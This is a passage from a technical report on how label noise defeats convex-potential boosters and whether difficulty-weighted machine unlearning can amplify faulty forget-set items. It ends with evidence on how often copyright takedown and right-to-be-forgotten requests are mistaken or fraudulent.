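With 5% of labels changed, boosting went from clearly better than bagging to clearly worse. At 20%, boosting lost to a single tree on six of the nine data sets, while bagging beat the single tree on seven and tied on two. Randomization also beat boosting at 20%, by five wins to none.

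Dietterich warns that his significance test finds differences too readily, but that is unlikely to explain so large a reversal. He changed the labels before splitting the data, so some test labels were wrong too. This raises the measured error of every method and doesn't obviously favor bagging. Tests in *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) also found bagging more resilient to noise than boosting.

To check the cause, Dietterich tracked the weights on the "sick" data set, which had 560 corrupted training examples and 2,240 clean ones. The corrupted examples were 20% of the data, but their share of the weight quickly rose to about 50% and stayed there. The average corrupted example then had about four times the weight of the average clean one.

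Four is far less than 4,800 because a heavy example is rarely misclassified for long. Training strongly pushes the next tree to fit it, and its weight falls once a tree does. But corrupted examples still do great damage when they hold 50% of the weight. A classifier that gave every training example its *true* label would be marked wrong on exactly the corrupted ones, so its weighted error would be 0.5 and AdaBoost would give it no vote. In the experiment, the individual trees had error rates of about 45% on test data, close to guessing.

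Dietterich also suggests why wrong labels harm bagging less. Each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out 36.8% of the examples on average, so a different set of wrong labels is missing each time. He found this harder to check than the explanation for boosting and left it as a hypothesis.

### Long and Servedio's theorem

The exponential in AdaBoost's update is an obvious possible cause, and other researchers designed boosters with gentler weights, in some cases specifically to cope with wrong labels. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a very broad class of such changes cannot solve the problem.

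Their proof covers boosters that combine base classifiers into a score F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_nh_n(x) and predict its sign. The margin of an example is z = yF(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is confidently right. The booster chooses the α's to make the sum of φ(z) over the training examples small, where φ is the potential. Long and Servedio call φ a convex potential if it meets these conditions:

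- φ is convex, never increases, and has a continuous derivative;
- φ′(0) < 0, and φ(z) approaches 0 as z grows.

In each round, the booster adjusts the α that reduces the sum fastest. To find that α, it weights each example in proportion to −φ′(z), the steepness of the potential at the example's margin.

| Algorithm | Potential φ(z) | Weight −φ′(z) | Weight at z = −5, relative to z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
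| AdaBoost | e^(−z) | e^(−z) | 148 |
| LogitBoost | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 1/(1 + e^z) | 1.99 |
| MadaBoost | 1 − z if z ≤ 0, otherwise e^(−z) | 1 if z ≤ 0, otherwise e^(−z) | 1 |

LogitBoost and MadaBoost cap the weight of any one example. But no convex potential can give a badly misclassified example less weight than a slightly misclassified one, because a non-increasing convex function never gets flatter as the margin z falls.

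The theorem is about random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with probability η. It holds for *every* convex potential φ and *every* noise rate η strictly between 0 and ½. For each such pair there is a set of four labeled examples, two of them identical, with these two properties:

- some combination of the two base classifiers gets all four examples right with a margin γ > 0 (after scaling the α's so that their sizes add up to 1);
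- the combination that minimizes the expected potential under noise gets two of the four wrong.

AdaBoost and similar boosters learn such a set easily without noise, but do no better than random guessing on it once noise is added. The examples depend on φ and η, so the theorem shows that each of these boosters fails on some data at each noise rate, which does not imply that they fail on most data.

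#### The four examples

Each example is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, and the two base classifiers return its coordinates, so F(x) = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. All four true labels are +1. The last column gives the scores that minimize AdaBoost's potential when γ = 0.05 and 10% of the labels flip.

| Example | Position | Copies | Score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.27 |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | 1 | 0.57 |
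| Penalizer | (γ, −γ) | 2 | −0.04 |

The first coordinate is positive in every case, so the rule "predict the sign of x₁" is always right. Any choice with α₁ > α₂ > 0 also classifies every example correctly. Without noise, a booster could bring the potential arbitrarily close to zero by making α₁ large enough, since all the margins would grow.

Label noise prevents this. The large-margin example has the label −1 a tenth of the time, which makes its margin −α₁. This flipped copy adds more to the total as α₁ grows, and the minimum is at α₁ = 1.27.

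With α₁ = 1.27 and α₂ = 0, the other three examples would each have a score of only 0.06, so most of their potential would remain. Raising α₂ reduces their total potential without affecting the large-margin example, whose second coordinate is zero. Each unit of α₂ raises the puller's score by 5γ and lowers each penalizer's score by γ. The puller's potential falls by more than the two penalizers' combined potential rises, so the total keeps falling until α₂ reaches 2.01. By then α₂ is larger than α₁, so both penalizers are misclassified.

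The average potential per example is 0.839 at the minimum, only slightly lower than the 0.866 for the best combination with α₂ = 0, which classifies every example correctly.

In this construction, the harmful flipped label belongs to the *easiest* example. A good classifier is most confident on this example, so flipping its label gives it the most negative margin. Capping the weights, as MadaBoost does, does not help, because the flipped copy still adds more to the total potential with every increase in α₁. Later algorithms such as BrownBoost and RobustBoost avoid this with non-convex potentials that level off.

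#### Early stopping, limits on the votes, and larger data sets

Stopping after a few rounds, a common safeguard against overfitting, also fails. Long and Servedio rotate the four points so that the bad minimum lies along one of the two base classifiers. The booster then picks that classifier in the first round, so even stopping after one round is too late.

The other safeguard is to limit the total size of the α's. For any fixed limit, Long and Servedio construct datasets on which the error is arbitrarily close to ½. A tight limit keeps all the margins near zero, where the potential is almost a straight line. Raising the margin of a correctly classified example then reduces the potential about as much as raising the margin of a misclassified one.

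These proofs use base classifiers that return graded scores. To test whether boosting would do better with classifiers that output only yes or no, Long and Servedio built a larger data set with 21 such features and 4,000 examples, in the same proportions of large-margin examples, pullers and penalizers. A majority vote of the features matches the original label on every example. They flipped 10% of the labels and ran each booster for 100 rounds on 100 data sets made this way. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The majority vote's error would be about 10% even if every flipped label counted as an error.

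Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014) repeated this kind of test in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, using 1,600 training examples and two margin widths. The table shows test error rates, measured against the true labels.

| Labels flipped | AdaBoost, narrow margin | LogitBoost, narrow margin | AdaBoost, wider margin | LogitBoost, wider margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
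| 10% | 23% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 12% | 11% |

With the narrow margin, flipping 10% of the labels did nearly as much damage as flipping 30%, but both boosters still performed well at 10% when the margin was wider. The failure is therefore real but depends heavily on the data, which is expected because the theorem's examples are chosen to suit the noise rate.

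### The dispute over the cause

In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) dispute the conclusion many later papers drew from the theorem, that convex potentials are the problem. They point out that the result also involves an algorithm and a type of model, and that most papers citing it leave out the model, a linear combination of the base classifiers.

Their argument starts from an apparent paradox. If 10% of labels flip, each of the four examples has the label +1 with probability 0.9. Anyone who knew these probabilities would predict +1 every time and be right. Many convex potentials, including LogitBoost's, come from proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Minimizing such a loss should therefore lead to the right answer, yet on these examples it produces a classifier no more accurate than a coin flip.

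This happens because a linear model cannot express the right answer. All four examples have the same probability of being positive, so they should have the same score. For AdaBoost's potential, the ideal score is 1.10, which would reduce the average potential to 0.6. But no choice of α₁ and α₂ gives the points (1, 0), (γ, 5γ) and (γ, −γ) equal scores other than zero. The model has to compromise, and the choice of potential determines which compromise gives the lowest average.

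Mansour and colleagues then built ModaBoost, a booster that follows the same general procedure as Long and Servedio's but can train several types of model. They ran it on the four examples with four different losses. Linear models fell to chance accuracy once γ was small enough, whichever loss they used. Decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers (which copy the labels of the closest training examples) reached the ideal prediction every time. They also extended the negative result for linear models to losses that treat the two classes differently, where accuracy can be even worse than chance.

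The published version of *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) attributes the failure to linear models and concludes that neither the loss nor the algorithm is at fault. The 2022 version, however, says that it would be an overstatement to blame the model alone.

They are right that the theorem depends on the linear model, but the success of decision trees on these data is weak evidence that flexible models are safe. All four true labels are +1, so a tree with no branches, which gives every input the same answer, is already perfect. Mansour and colleagues have a more general result for trees, but they assume that the training data cover every possible input and don't consider how well the model does on new ones. Under that assumption, a branch gets the right answer as long as most of its labels are right. With limited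 data, a branch may contain only one example, and if that example is mislabeled, the tree will learn the wrong label.

In Dietterich's experiments, wrong labels still badly hurt the accuracy of boosted decision trees, which are far more flexible than a linear combination of two coordinates. Flexibility seems to replace one failure with another. A model that is too simple fits the correctly labeled examples poorly in order to accommodate the wrong labels, while a very flexible one can learn the wrong labels.

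#### The unhinged loss

Another response keeps both the linear model and convexity but drops the requirement that φ approach zero. In 2015 van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the "unhinged" loss, φ(z) = 1 − z, which becomes negative for large margins. If a fraction η of labels flip, its expected value for an example with score F and true label +1 is

$$(1-\eta)(1-F)+\eta(1+F)=1-(1-2\eta)F.$$

Noise makes the line less steep but does not change which scores are best, so the minimizer is the same with or without noise when the size of the α's is limited.

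This robustness comes at a high price. The slope of 1 − z is the same everywhere, so every example has the same weight, however badly the model does on it. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, show that the resulting classifier can fail even when all the labels are correct. They again use points whose true labels are all +1:

- (1, 0), with a quarter of the weight;
- (γ, √(1 − γ²)), with a quarter;
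- (γ, −2γ), with half.

The sign of x₁ again classifies every example correctly. But minimizing the unhinged loss makes (α₁, α₂) point in the direction of the weighted average of the examples, which for γ = 0.05 is (0.288, 0.200). Up to scaling, the third point then has a score of 0.05 × 0.288 − 0.10 × 0.200 = −0.006, so it is misclassified and the error rate is ½. The robustness result guarantees only that adding noise doesn't make this error rate worse.

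The unhinged loss is also useless for boosting because the weights never change, so the weak learner can return the same classifier in every round. Long and Servedio note that this loss has still given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so their example is a worst case too. The example does show that a booster with equal weights can no longer concentrate on its mistakes, including those on correctly labeled examples.

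### Random and malicious noise

All these results concern labels that flip at random. Malicious noise is a harsher model. The examples to corrupt are still chosen at random, but an adversary can then replace each one with any input and any label. The difference can be large, as the four examples show.

With AdaBoost's potential and a wider margin of γ = 0.1, flipping 10% of labels at random puts the minimum at α₁ = 1.40 and α₂ = 0.95. Since α₁ is larger, the classifier gets all four examples right. If an adversary instead replaces a random 10% of the training data with copies of the large-margin example labeled −1, the minimum moves to α₁ = 0.60 and α₂ = 1.53. The classifier then gets both penalizers wrong, which halves its accuracy at the same noise rate.

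Some boosters that do not minimize a convex potential have strong guarantees against random flips. They build a branching program, a kind of decision diagram that sends different inputs to different weak classifiers. Long and Servedio report that these boosters tolerate any noise rate η below ½. Given enough rounds, their accuracy on the true labels comes as close as desired to 1 − η, and no booster that treats its weak learner as a black box can guarantee more. On the four examples, accuracy above 75% means that all four are right, so a branching-program booster gets them all right whenever η is below ¼.

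The guarantees against malicious noise are weaker. Smooth boosters, which limit how much weight any one example can receive, tolerate malicious noise up to a rate that depends on the margin γ. Convex potential boosters have no guarantee at a fixed rate even for random flips, so they have none against an adversary, who can do at least as much harm as random flips. Long and Servedio leave open whether these boosters can tolerate random flips at some lower rate that depends on the margin.

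## Whether the boosting failure carries over to unlearning

AdaBoost does badly on mislabeled data because it gives more weight to examples where the classifier's prediction differs from the label, even when the prediction is right and the label is wrong. Difficulty-weighted unlearning can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a filter accidentally puts a clean photograph of a cat in the forget set. A good unlearned model should still recognize the cat. But a saturation weight stays high while the model gives an example high probability, so unlearning keeps pushing the model to forget the photograph.

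### The two procedures side by side

The table compares AdaBoost on a mislabeled example with saturation weighting on a clean photograph that does not belong in the forget set.

| | AdaBoost | Unlearning with saturation weights |
|---|---|---|
| What competes for weight | All training examples | Forget examples only |
| What counts as failure | The classifier contradicts the recorded label | The model still gives the recorded label high probability |
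| What a good model does with the faulty item | Contradicts its label | Still recognizes it |
| What keeps the faulty item "failing" | Similar examples with correct labels | Similar examples in the retain set |
| Largest weight before rescaling | No limit | 1 |
| Result | A vote of many classifiers | One updated model |

Unlearning methods normally weight the retain examples equally. Shao and colleagues tried applying DRO to the retain loss as well, but got better results without it.

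Many *valid* forget examples also "fail" in this sense, since a retrained model still recognizes most photographs in a random forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* shows that the chance of the retrained model's accuracy on F differing from its test accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2|F|ε²). For 5,000 photographs and a difference of three percentage points, that is about 1 in 4,000. A cat photograph flagged by mistake looks just like the many cat photographs that belong in such a set, so remaining probability gives no basis for singling it out.

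Faulty items stand out when the valid ones have little in common with the retain set. For example, if a developer wants to remove every truck and a few cats end up in the forget set by mistake, the cats stand out because the retain set still contains many cats and no trucks.

### A possible feedback loop

With dynamic weights, the mistake could grow as unlearning proceeds:

1. A forget step lowers the probability of "cat" for the flagged photograph, and also for similar cats in the retain set.
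2. The retain loss on those cats rises, so the next retain step raises the probability of "cat" again, for them and for the flagged photograph.
3. The trucks have no such support and keep losing probability.
4. The rule recomputes the weights. The flagged cat now has one of the highest remaining probabilities, so it gets a larger share of the next forget step.

Published work supports each step separately, but the claim that they form a loop is this report's inference, as are the worked numbers and predictions in the rest of this section.

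The second step follows from a calculation by Chen and colleagues. When the model takes a small training step on a retain example z_r, with step size η, the loss on a forget example z_f changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z_f)\cdot\nabla L(z_r).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the retain step lowers the loss on the forget example, undoing some of the forgetting. If they point in opposite directions, the retain step helps the model forget. Chen and colleagues add that the conflict can worsen after several rounds of unlearning on the same forget set.

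Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, measured how closely the average forget and retain gradients align. The alignment was positive in every setting, but it was high for a random tenth of the training images and for TOFU, and low when the forget set was a whole class. A forget set of trucks should therefore conflict little with the retain set overall, and a few cats included by mistake would be the exception. Their result is an average over the forget set, so it does not show how individual faulty items behave.

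*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that unlearning some texts weakened a language model's memory of similar texts, as the first step of the loop requires. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found on four datasets that when near-copies of the forget examples stayed in the training data, the copies' influence remained and made forgetting the targets less effective.

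*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves more generally that, in any parameter direction where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly, a sufficiently small update that improves one objective must worsen the other. These analyses mostly concern losses and gradients, but *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) derives how the interaction between the forget and retain sets affects the model's outputs, where the loop would have to appear.

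### An illustration with 100 forget examples

Suppose a forget set has 95 valid photographs and 5 clean ones included by mistake. After some unlearning, the valid photographs have fallen to p = 0.05, while the retain loss has kept the clean ones at p = 0.9. The weights are proportional to p^(1/T), as in BalDRO-DV with gradient ascent or in LoReUn-d. At T = 1, the clean photographs have a total weight of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and the valid ones 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, so 5% of the photographs have 49% of the weight.

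These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the weight is divided among all 100 photographs at once. A photograph's share of the update also depends on its gradient as well as its weight. A classifier computes a raw score for each label before turning the scores into probabilities, and gradient ascent pushes the score down in proportion to 1 − p. This is the same factor as in the linear classifier earlier, and it also follows from a derivation in *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025). The factor is 0.1 for a faulty photograph and 0.95 for a valid one.

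Random relabeling has the opposite pattern. Training on a new label pushes the old label's score down in proportion to p, which is 0.9 for a faulty photograph and 0.05 for a valid one. The table shows the share of this push that goes to the five faulty photographs.

| Weight | Share of weight | Share of push, gradient ascent | Share of push, random relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 0.6% | 49% |
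| p (T = 1) | 49% | 9% | 94% |
| p^0.5 (T = 2) | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| p^0.2 (T = 5) | 9% | 1% | 63% |

(The last column applies to LoReUn-d but not to BalDRO-DV, whose weights change with relabeling.)

With gradient ascent, weighting at T = 1 makes the faulty photographs' share of the push about sixteen times larger, but still only 9%. If unlearning continued until the valid photographs fell to p = 0.001 while the faulty ones stayed at 0.9, the faulty ones would have 98% of the weight and 83% of the push. With relabeling, the faulty photographs receive about half of the push even under equal weights, and weighting makes this much worse.

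The temperature tests by Li and colleagues fit this difference, although their forget sets had no deliberate errors. Low temperatures reduced retain and test accuracy with random relabeling, but lowering the temperature raised both with gradient ascent plus a retain loss.

The faulty photographs' share of the weight also depends on the settings used. At a temperature of 10, Li and colleagues' best setting for gradient ascent, they would have less than 7% of the weight. BalDRO-G, which keeps the half of each batch with the highest forget loss, could at most double their share, to 10%. BalDRO-DV did best at T = 2, but Shao and colleagues combined it with NPO, which applies its own weight. If NPO's β is 1, the two weights multiply to give exactly 2r, where r is the fraction of the original probability that remains. If all the photographs started at the same probability, the faulty share would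 again be 49%, though the overall update would shrink as NPO's weight fell.

Batching also reduces the effect. In a large forget set with the same proportions, 44% of batches of 16 would contain no faulty photographs. Since the weights in every batch add up to 1, faulty photographs would receive about 34% of the weight on average at T = 1.

### How far the loop can go

The illustration assumes that the faulty photographs stay at 0.9, but a large enough forget weight would overpower the retain loss. *Ascent Fails to Forget* gives a small example in which the two losses cancel. Four training points have the same position and label, and a developer wants to forget two of them. Retraining would still use the other two. Under gradient ascent with a retain loss, the update from each forget copy is equal and opposite to the update from a retained copy, so the four points cancel out. The model then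 settles on a decision boundary that misclassifies the two retained copies.

Suppose the five faulty photographs are exact copies of a tenth of the retain set, and the forget and retain losses count equally (γ = 1). The retain loss then pushes their shared score up with a force of 0.10 × (1 − p), while gradient ascent pushes it down with a force of (1 − p) times their share of the total forget-set weight. The photographs stay recognizable as long as that share is below 10%.

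With equal weights the share is 5%, so the retain loss outweighs the forget loss. The same is true at T = 5, where the share is at most about 9% while the valid photographs are at 0.05. At T = 2 and T = 1 the forget loss outweighs the retain loss at first, and the photographs lose probability until their share drops to 10%, which happens at p = 0.22 for T = 2 and p = 0.11 for T = 1. The matching tenth of the retain set loses just as much probability.

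In this simplified case, weighting causes real damage where unweighted unlearning would have stalled harmlessly. The weight also levels off, as it did for the corrupted examples in Dietterich's experiment. Real photographs are similar rather than identical, so a network can partly separate a flagged cat from the retained ones, and the damage should be smaller.

This outcome depends on rescaling, which transfers the weight the valid photographs lose to the faulty ones. Without rescaling, NPO's weights only fall, so five faulty photographs out of 100 could never have more than their initial weight, which is 5% of the starting total. Their share of the current total would grow only because the valid photographs' weights were falling.

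### How each kind of faulty item fares

A rule that is risky for clean photographs can be safe for another kind of faulty item. The table shows how much emphasis each approach is expected to place on each kind. For gradient ascent, emphasis means the size of the update rather than an explicit weight.

| Faulty item | Saturation weights | Gradient ascent, importance weights | Weights based on memorization |
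|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and typical, wrongly included | High, with a growing share | Low | Low |
| Never learned | Low at first | High | None |
| Wrong label that the model learned | High at first, then falling | Low at first, then rising | High |
| Wrong label that the model never learned | Low at first | High | None |

Kim and colleagues provide direct evidence about gradient ascent on *never-learned items*. They split the first-order damage to the retain set into a part from question-and-answer pairs the model had learned and a part from pairs it had never seen. Each part is the group's share of the forget set times the product of the group's gradient and the retain gradient. This gradient product was far larger for the unseen pairs throughout unlearning. They explain that the unseen pairs have no specific memory to target, so their gradients overlap broadly with what the model needs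 for everything else.

If weights replace the group shares in this formula, a saturation weight should reduce the damage. Suppose half of the forget set was never learned and has p = 0.10, while the other half is memorized and has p = 0.99. Weighting by p cuts the never-learned half's share of the weight from 50% to 9%. This protection may not last, because once the memorized half has also fallen to 0.10, probability no longer separates the two groups.

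*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) traces the same weakness of gradient ascent, at the token level, to a factor of 1/p in the gradient of log p. Weighting by a power of p counteracts this factor. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely output can also distort other outputs. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), most of the probability removed by such an update goes to the output that was already the most likely, and the effect is stronger the less likely the target was.

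For a corrupted label, the outcome depends on whether the model learned it. Suppose the forget set contains a photograph of a dog that was labeled "cat" in the training data. If the model memorized that label, the probability of "cat" might be 0.80. The saturation weight then starts high, and a weight based on memorization is also high. But the retained photographs of dogs are labeled "dog", so the retain loss helps the model forget "cat". The probability of "cat" and the saturation weight should both drop quickly, so no loop develops.

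If the wrong label appeared only in the unlearning request, the model learned "dog" and might give "cat" a probability of 0.02. The example then behaves like any item the model never learned.

A model may or may not have learned the wrong labels in its training data. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that models usually learn atypical, highly memorized examples late in training, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that predictions on noisy examples flip to the wrong answer more often during training. A model that stopped training early may therefore never have learned a wrong label that a fully trained model has memorized.

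Memorization is also a less reliable guide to difficulty for text the model saw only once. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method*, the two were weakly correlated for text that appeared once in training and strongly correlated for repeated text.

A passage with missing words, as in the requests Wang and colleagues study, probably mixes both cases. The model can still predict some words from the remaining context, and these would keep high saturation weights. Words after a gap may look as though the model never learned them. A rule could treat the two groups differently if it weights single tokens, as SatImp does, but not if it weights whole passages.

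*Crafted items* can fall in more than one row of the table, because an attacker who knows the weighting rule can look for an input that gets a high weight, whether the rule gives more weight to high or low probabilities.

### Where the analogy breaks

AdaBoost's weights have no upper limit, but a saturation weight can't exceed 1 because probabilities can't. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) similarly notes that the forget loss, log p, can't rise above 0. A faulty item can therefore gain weight only relative to the valid items, as their weights fall.

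The two methods also treat the most resistant examples differently. AdaBoost acts most strongly on its worst mistakes. Gradient ascent with a weight of p acts on each example with strength p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 1. In this respect, weighted gradient ascent is closer to robust boosters such as BrownBoost, whose potentials level off for badly misclassified examples.

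Random relabeling is much closer to ordinary boosting on noisy labels. With two classes, relabeling a forget example flips its label. The push on the old label is p, the same weight that LogitBoost gives to the flipped example. If forget and retain examples count equally, relabeling a random tenth of the data amounts to training with 10% label noise.

Relabeling the forget set and training a linear model all the way to the minimum is essentially the setting of Long and Servedio's theorem, by which any convex potential fails on some data with flipped labels. This overlap has little to do with mislabeled or poisoned examples, since relabeling flips the labels of valid examples too. The theorem does not cover deep networks, gradient ascent, or an objective that reweights only the forget set, so it does not prove that difficulty-weighted unlearning fails.

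Unlearning usually stops early as well. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) notes that developers typically limit gradient ascent to a few epochs (passes through the data) to avoid collapse, and Li and colleagues train their image classifiers for ten. The loop takes time to develop because every example starts with a high probability and the valid ones have to fall first. But *Ascent Fails to Forget* points out that these methods have no clear stopping rule. A developer who waits until every forget example has a low probability would keep training because of the faulty ones, which would give the loop enough time to develop.

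Finally, a booster keeps its earlier classifiers and adds new ones, so a classifier that fits wrong labels is one vote among many. Unlearning overwrites a single model, so a bad update affects all of its later behavior, although the next retain step may repair some of the damage.

### Predictions to test

A good first test would be to forget one class of images and replace a known share of the forget set with clean images from other classes. *Ready2Unlearn* (2025) comes close. It mixed retain examples into forget sets of handwritten digits and microscope images of tissue, and performance on the retained data got slightly worse as their share grew. But it did not weight examples by difficulty, so it cannot show whether weighting makes such mistakes worse. If the reasoning above is right, experiments should find the following:

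- **Clean images gain weight over time.** With LoReUn-d or BalDRO-DV, their share should rise above the contamination rate as the valid images lose probability. If they lose probability just as fast as the valid ones, there is no loop. In a random forget set, clean images included by mistake should gain no more weight than similar valid ones.
- **Fixed weights stop the growth.** With LoReUn-s, the faulty share of the total weight should stay constant. If LoReUn-s and LoReUn-d do equal damage, the cause is the high starting probability of the clean images rather than a loop.
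- **Similar retain examples drive the effect.** *When Retain Constraints Conflict* (2026) relaxes the retain loss for examples close to the forget set, which brought models closer to retraining when the two sets overlapped heavily. With faulty images in the forget set, the same change should let them lose probability faster and slow the growth of their weight. It would also remove the protection that kept the model able to recognize them.
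- **Random relabeling does more damage than gradient ascent** at the same weights and contamination rate, mostly to retain examples that resemble the faulty ones. Lower temperatures should increase the damage, and rules that do not rescale their weights should limit it.
- **Never-learned items reverse the ranking.** Importance weights and plain gradient ascent should harm the retain set most, and saturation weights least. The advantage of saturation weights should shrink as the valid items are forgotten.
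- **The same wrong label has different effects depending on training.** Two models could receive identical forget requests after only one of them had learned the wrong labels. Gradient ascent should start with a much larger push on those items in the model that never learned them, and saturation weights should narrow the gap.

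## How often deletion requests are wrong in practice

Weighting can only magnify faulty items that are already in the forget set, so its risk depends on how common they are. Companies publish little about the requests they receive to make a model forget, so the best available evidence comes from records of similar requests: copyright takedown notices, requests to remove search results about a person, and removal requests on YouTube. Some of these records separate honest error from fraud and from overreach, where someone asks for more than the law allows.

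### Copyright takedown notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, protects websites and search engines from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove material when a rightsholder sends a notice. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) checked by hand a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from the 108 million that reached Lumen, a public archive of notices, between May and October 2013. Nearly all had gone to Google, and every request in the sample appeared to come from automated software.

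In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material was clearly not the work named in the notice. For example, a notice about the song "Free" by The Bees pointed to a documentary called *Vanishing of the Bees*. These look like honest errors, often caused by software matching common words.

A much larger share, 28.4%, raised clear questions about validity. Some notices did not properly identify the work or the material to remove, some targeted possibly lawful uses such as remixes (7.3%), and a few were not about copyright at all (2.3%). Urban and colleagues say that these requests needed human review. They do not say that all of them were wrong, and a vague notice can still concern a real infringement.

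The reported margin of error of 2.29 percentage points is correct for a share near 50%, but for a share of 4.2% the sampling error is only about 0.9 points. Bias is a bigger concern, because in 26% of cases the material was no longer online and the reviewers normally assumed that the request had been valid. If all the mismatches came from the other 74%, the mismatch rate among requests the reviewers could check was about 5.7%.

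Critics think people have read too much into the larger figure. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the figure covers only notices in the Lumen archive, most of them sent to Google. Urban and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say Google, which helped fund the work, did not direct it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) adds that many researchers in this field have a particular interest in protecting online speech, and that data from rightsholders would give a fuller picture.

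Urban and colleagues also sampled 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, most of them from individuals and small businesses. Of these, 70.2% raised serious questions, but one person had sent more than half of the sample. Most of her requests targeted writing she considered defamatory or threatening, which is not a copyright matter. Without her requests, the share was 36.8%. An average rate can therefore hide batches that are almost entirely faulty.

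### Requests to remove things that are not there

Google received more than five billion takedown requests for its search engine in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. It removed about 54% of the reported links. Another 35% were not in its index, 8% were duplicates, and Google took no action on 3%. Van der Sar found in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* that most of the links reported by the top sender in November 2026 were also not in the index.

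A link outside Google's index resembles an item that a model never learned, since there is nothing to remove. Requests to remove such links are not necessarily mistaken, because the senders' software sometimes predicts the addresses that pirate sites will use next, and Google blocks those links in advance. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an output filter. An unlearning update on an item the model never learned has no such benefit and can damage the model.

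### Why a refused request is not always faulty

Refusal rates are a poor measure of how many deletion requests are wrong, because they mostly reflect each company's rules and bookkeeping. In the first half of 2026, Reddit removed 55% of the items that rightsholders reported, according to Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. Over the same period, Microsoft's Bing accepted 99.71% of 254.7 million reported links. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* leaves out requests that failed a preliminary review, so the figure does not mean that 99.71% of all requests were correct.

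The gap between refusal and error is even wider for privacy requests. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove results about them that are inaccurate, irrelevant or excessive. Microsoft's *"Right to be Forgotten" Requests* gives these figures for Bing from January to June 2026:

| | Links requested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21,027 | 56% |
| France | 4,780 | 36% |
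| Germany | 4,642 | 22% |
| All countries | 46,510 | 45% |

Google's record is similar. Fortune (2018) reported that Google had agreed to remove 43.4% of almost 2.5 million links by early 2018, and Polskie Radio reported that it approved about half of the 2025 requests from Poland.

For European requests, Microsoft weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. If a politician asks Bing to hide an accurate article about a past conviction, Microsoft may refuse even though the request gives a real name and identifies the right article. The 55% refusal rate therefore includes requests with errors, requests that overreach, and reasonable requests that were refused after a close decision.

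The contamination rate of a forget set depends on the faulty requests that a developer accepts. Refusal rates also do not measure this, because a refused request would never reach the forget set.

### Fraud and false identity

YouTube separates abuse from honest error in its figures for July to December 2023. It counts a copyright request as abuse if reviewers think someone deliberately made a false claim of ownership. It calls a request "invalid" if the sender misunderstood the law or the tool, or left out necessary information.

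| Tool | Who can use it | Abuse | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Limited access | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise web form | Limited access | 0.00% | 1.34% |

Abuse on the public form was still above 6% in 2025. That form attracts far more fraud than the restricted tools, but honest errors occur in all three.

These percentages cover only the faulty requests that YouTube caught. If its reviewers catch 80% of the faulty requests sent through the public form and never reject a valid one, the 12.65% of requests they reject would imply that another 3.2% are faulty but accepted, or 3.7% of accepted requests. If the reviewers catch only half, faulty requests make up 14.7% of those accepted.

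YouTube's abuse category includes people who use a fake name or claim to be a celebrity or a large company, but there is no separate count of them. The category also covers only copyright claims, and impostors may be more or less common among people who ask for personal data to be deleted. Experiments in which researchers pose as someone else measure how often a company's checks fail, not how often real impostors apply.

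Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, reports that fraudulent requests have led Google to remove thousands of articles from its search results. That is a tiny share of five billion requests, but it still harms the publishers whose reporting was removed.

### Building a forget set without seeing the training data

A takedown notice identifies a specific page, but someone who wants a language model to forget a song or a person usually cannot say which documents to remove, because they cannot see the training data. They may also ask for the model to forget facts it does not know, a problem that Kim and colleagues call forget-set misalignment. The developer has to turn the request into training examples, which can introduce faulty examples even when the request is valid.

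The requester could supply the text for the forget set, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *From Anchors to Supervision* that developers would find it hard to check and that it might include other people's data. Their alternative, MAGE, needs only a name or a short description. It queries the model repeatedly about the person, keeps the details that recur often enough, and queries the model further about those. The model then generates question-and-answer pairs for the forget set.

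Details the model repeats more often tend to appear in more pairs, so MAGE in effect gives strongly remembered material more weight before unlearning starts. MAGE does not check whether the answers are true, so if the model consistently confuses two people, facts about the wrong one could end up in the forget set.

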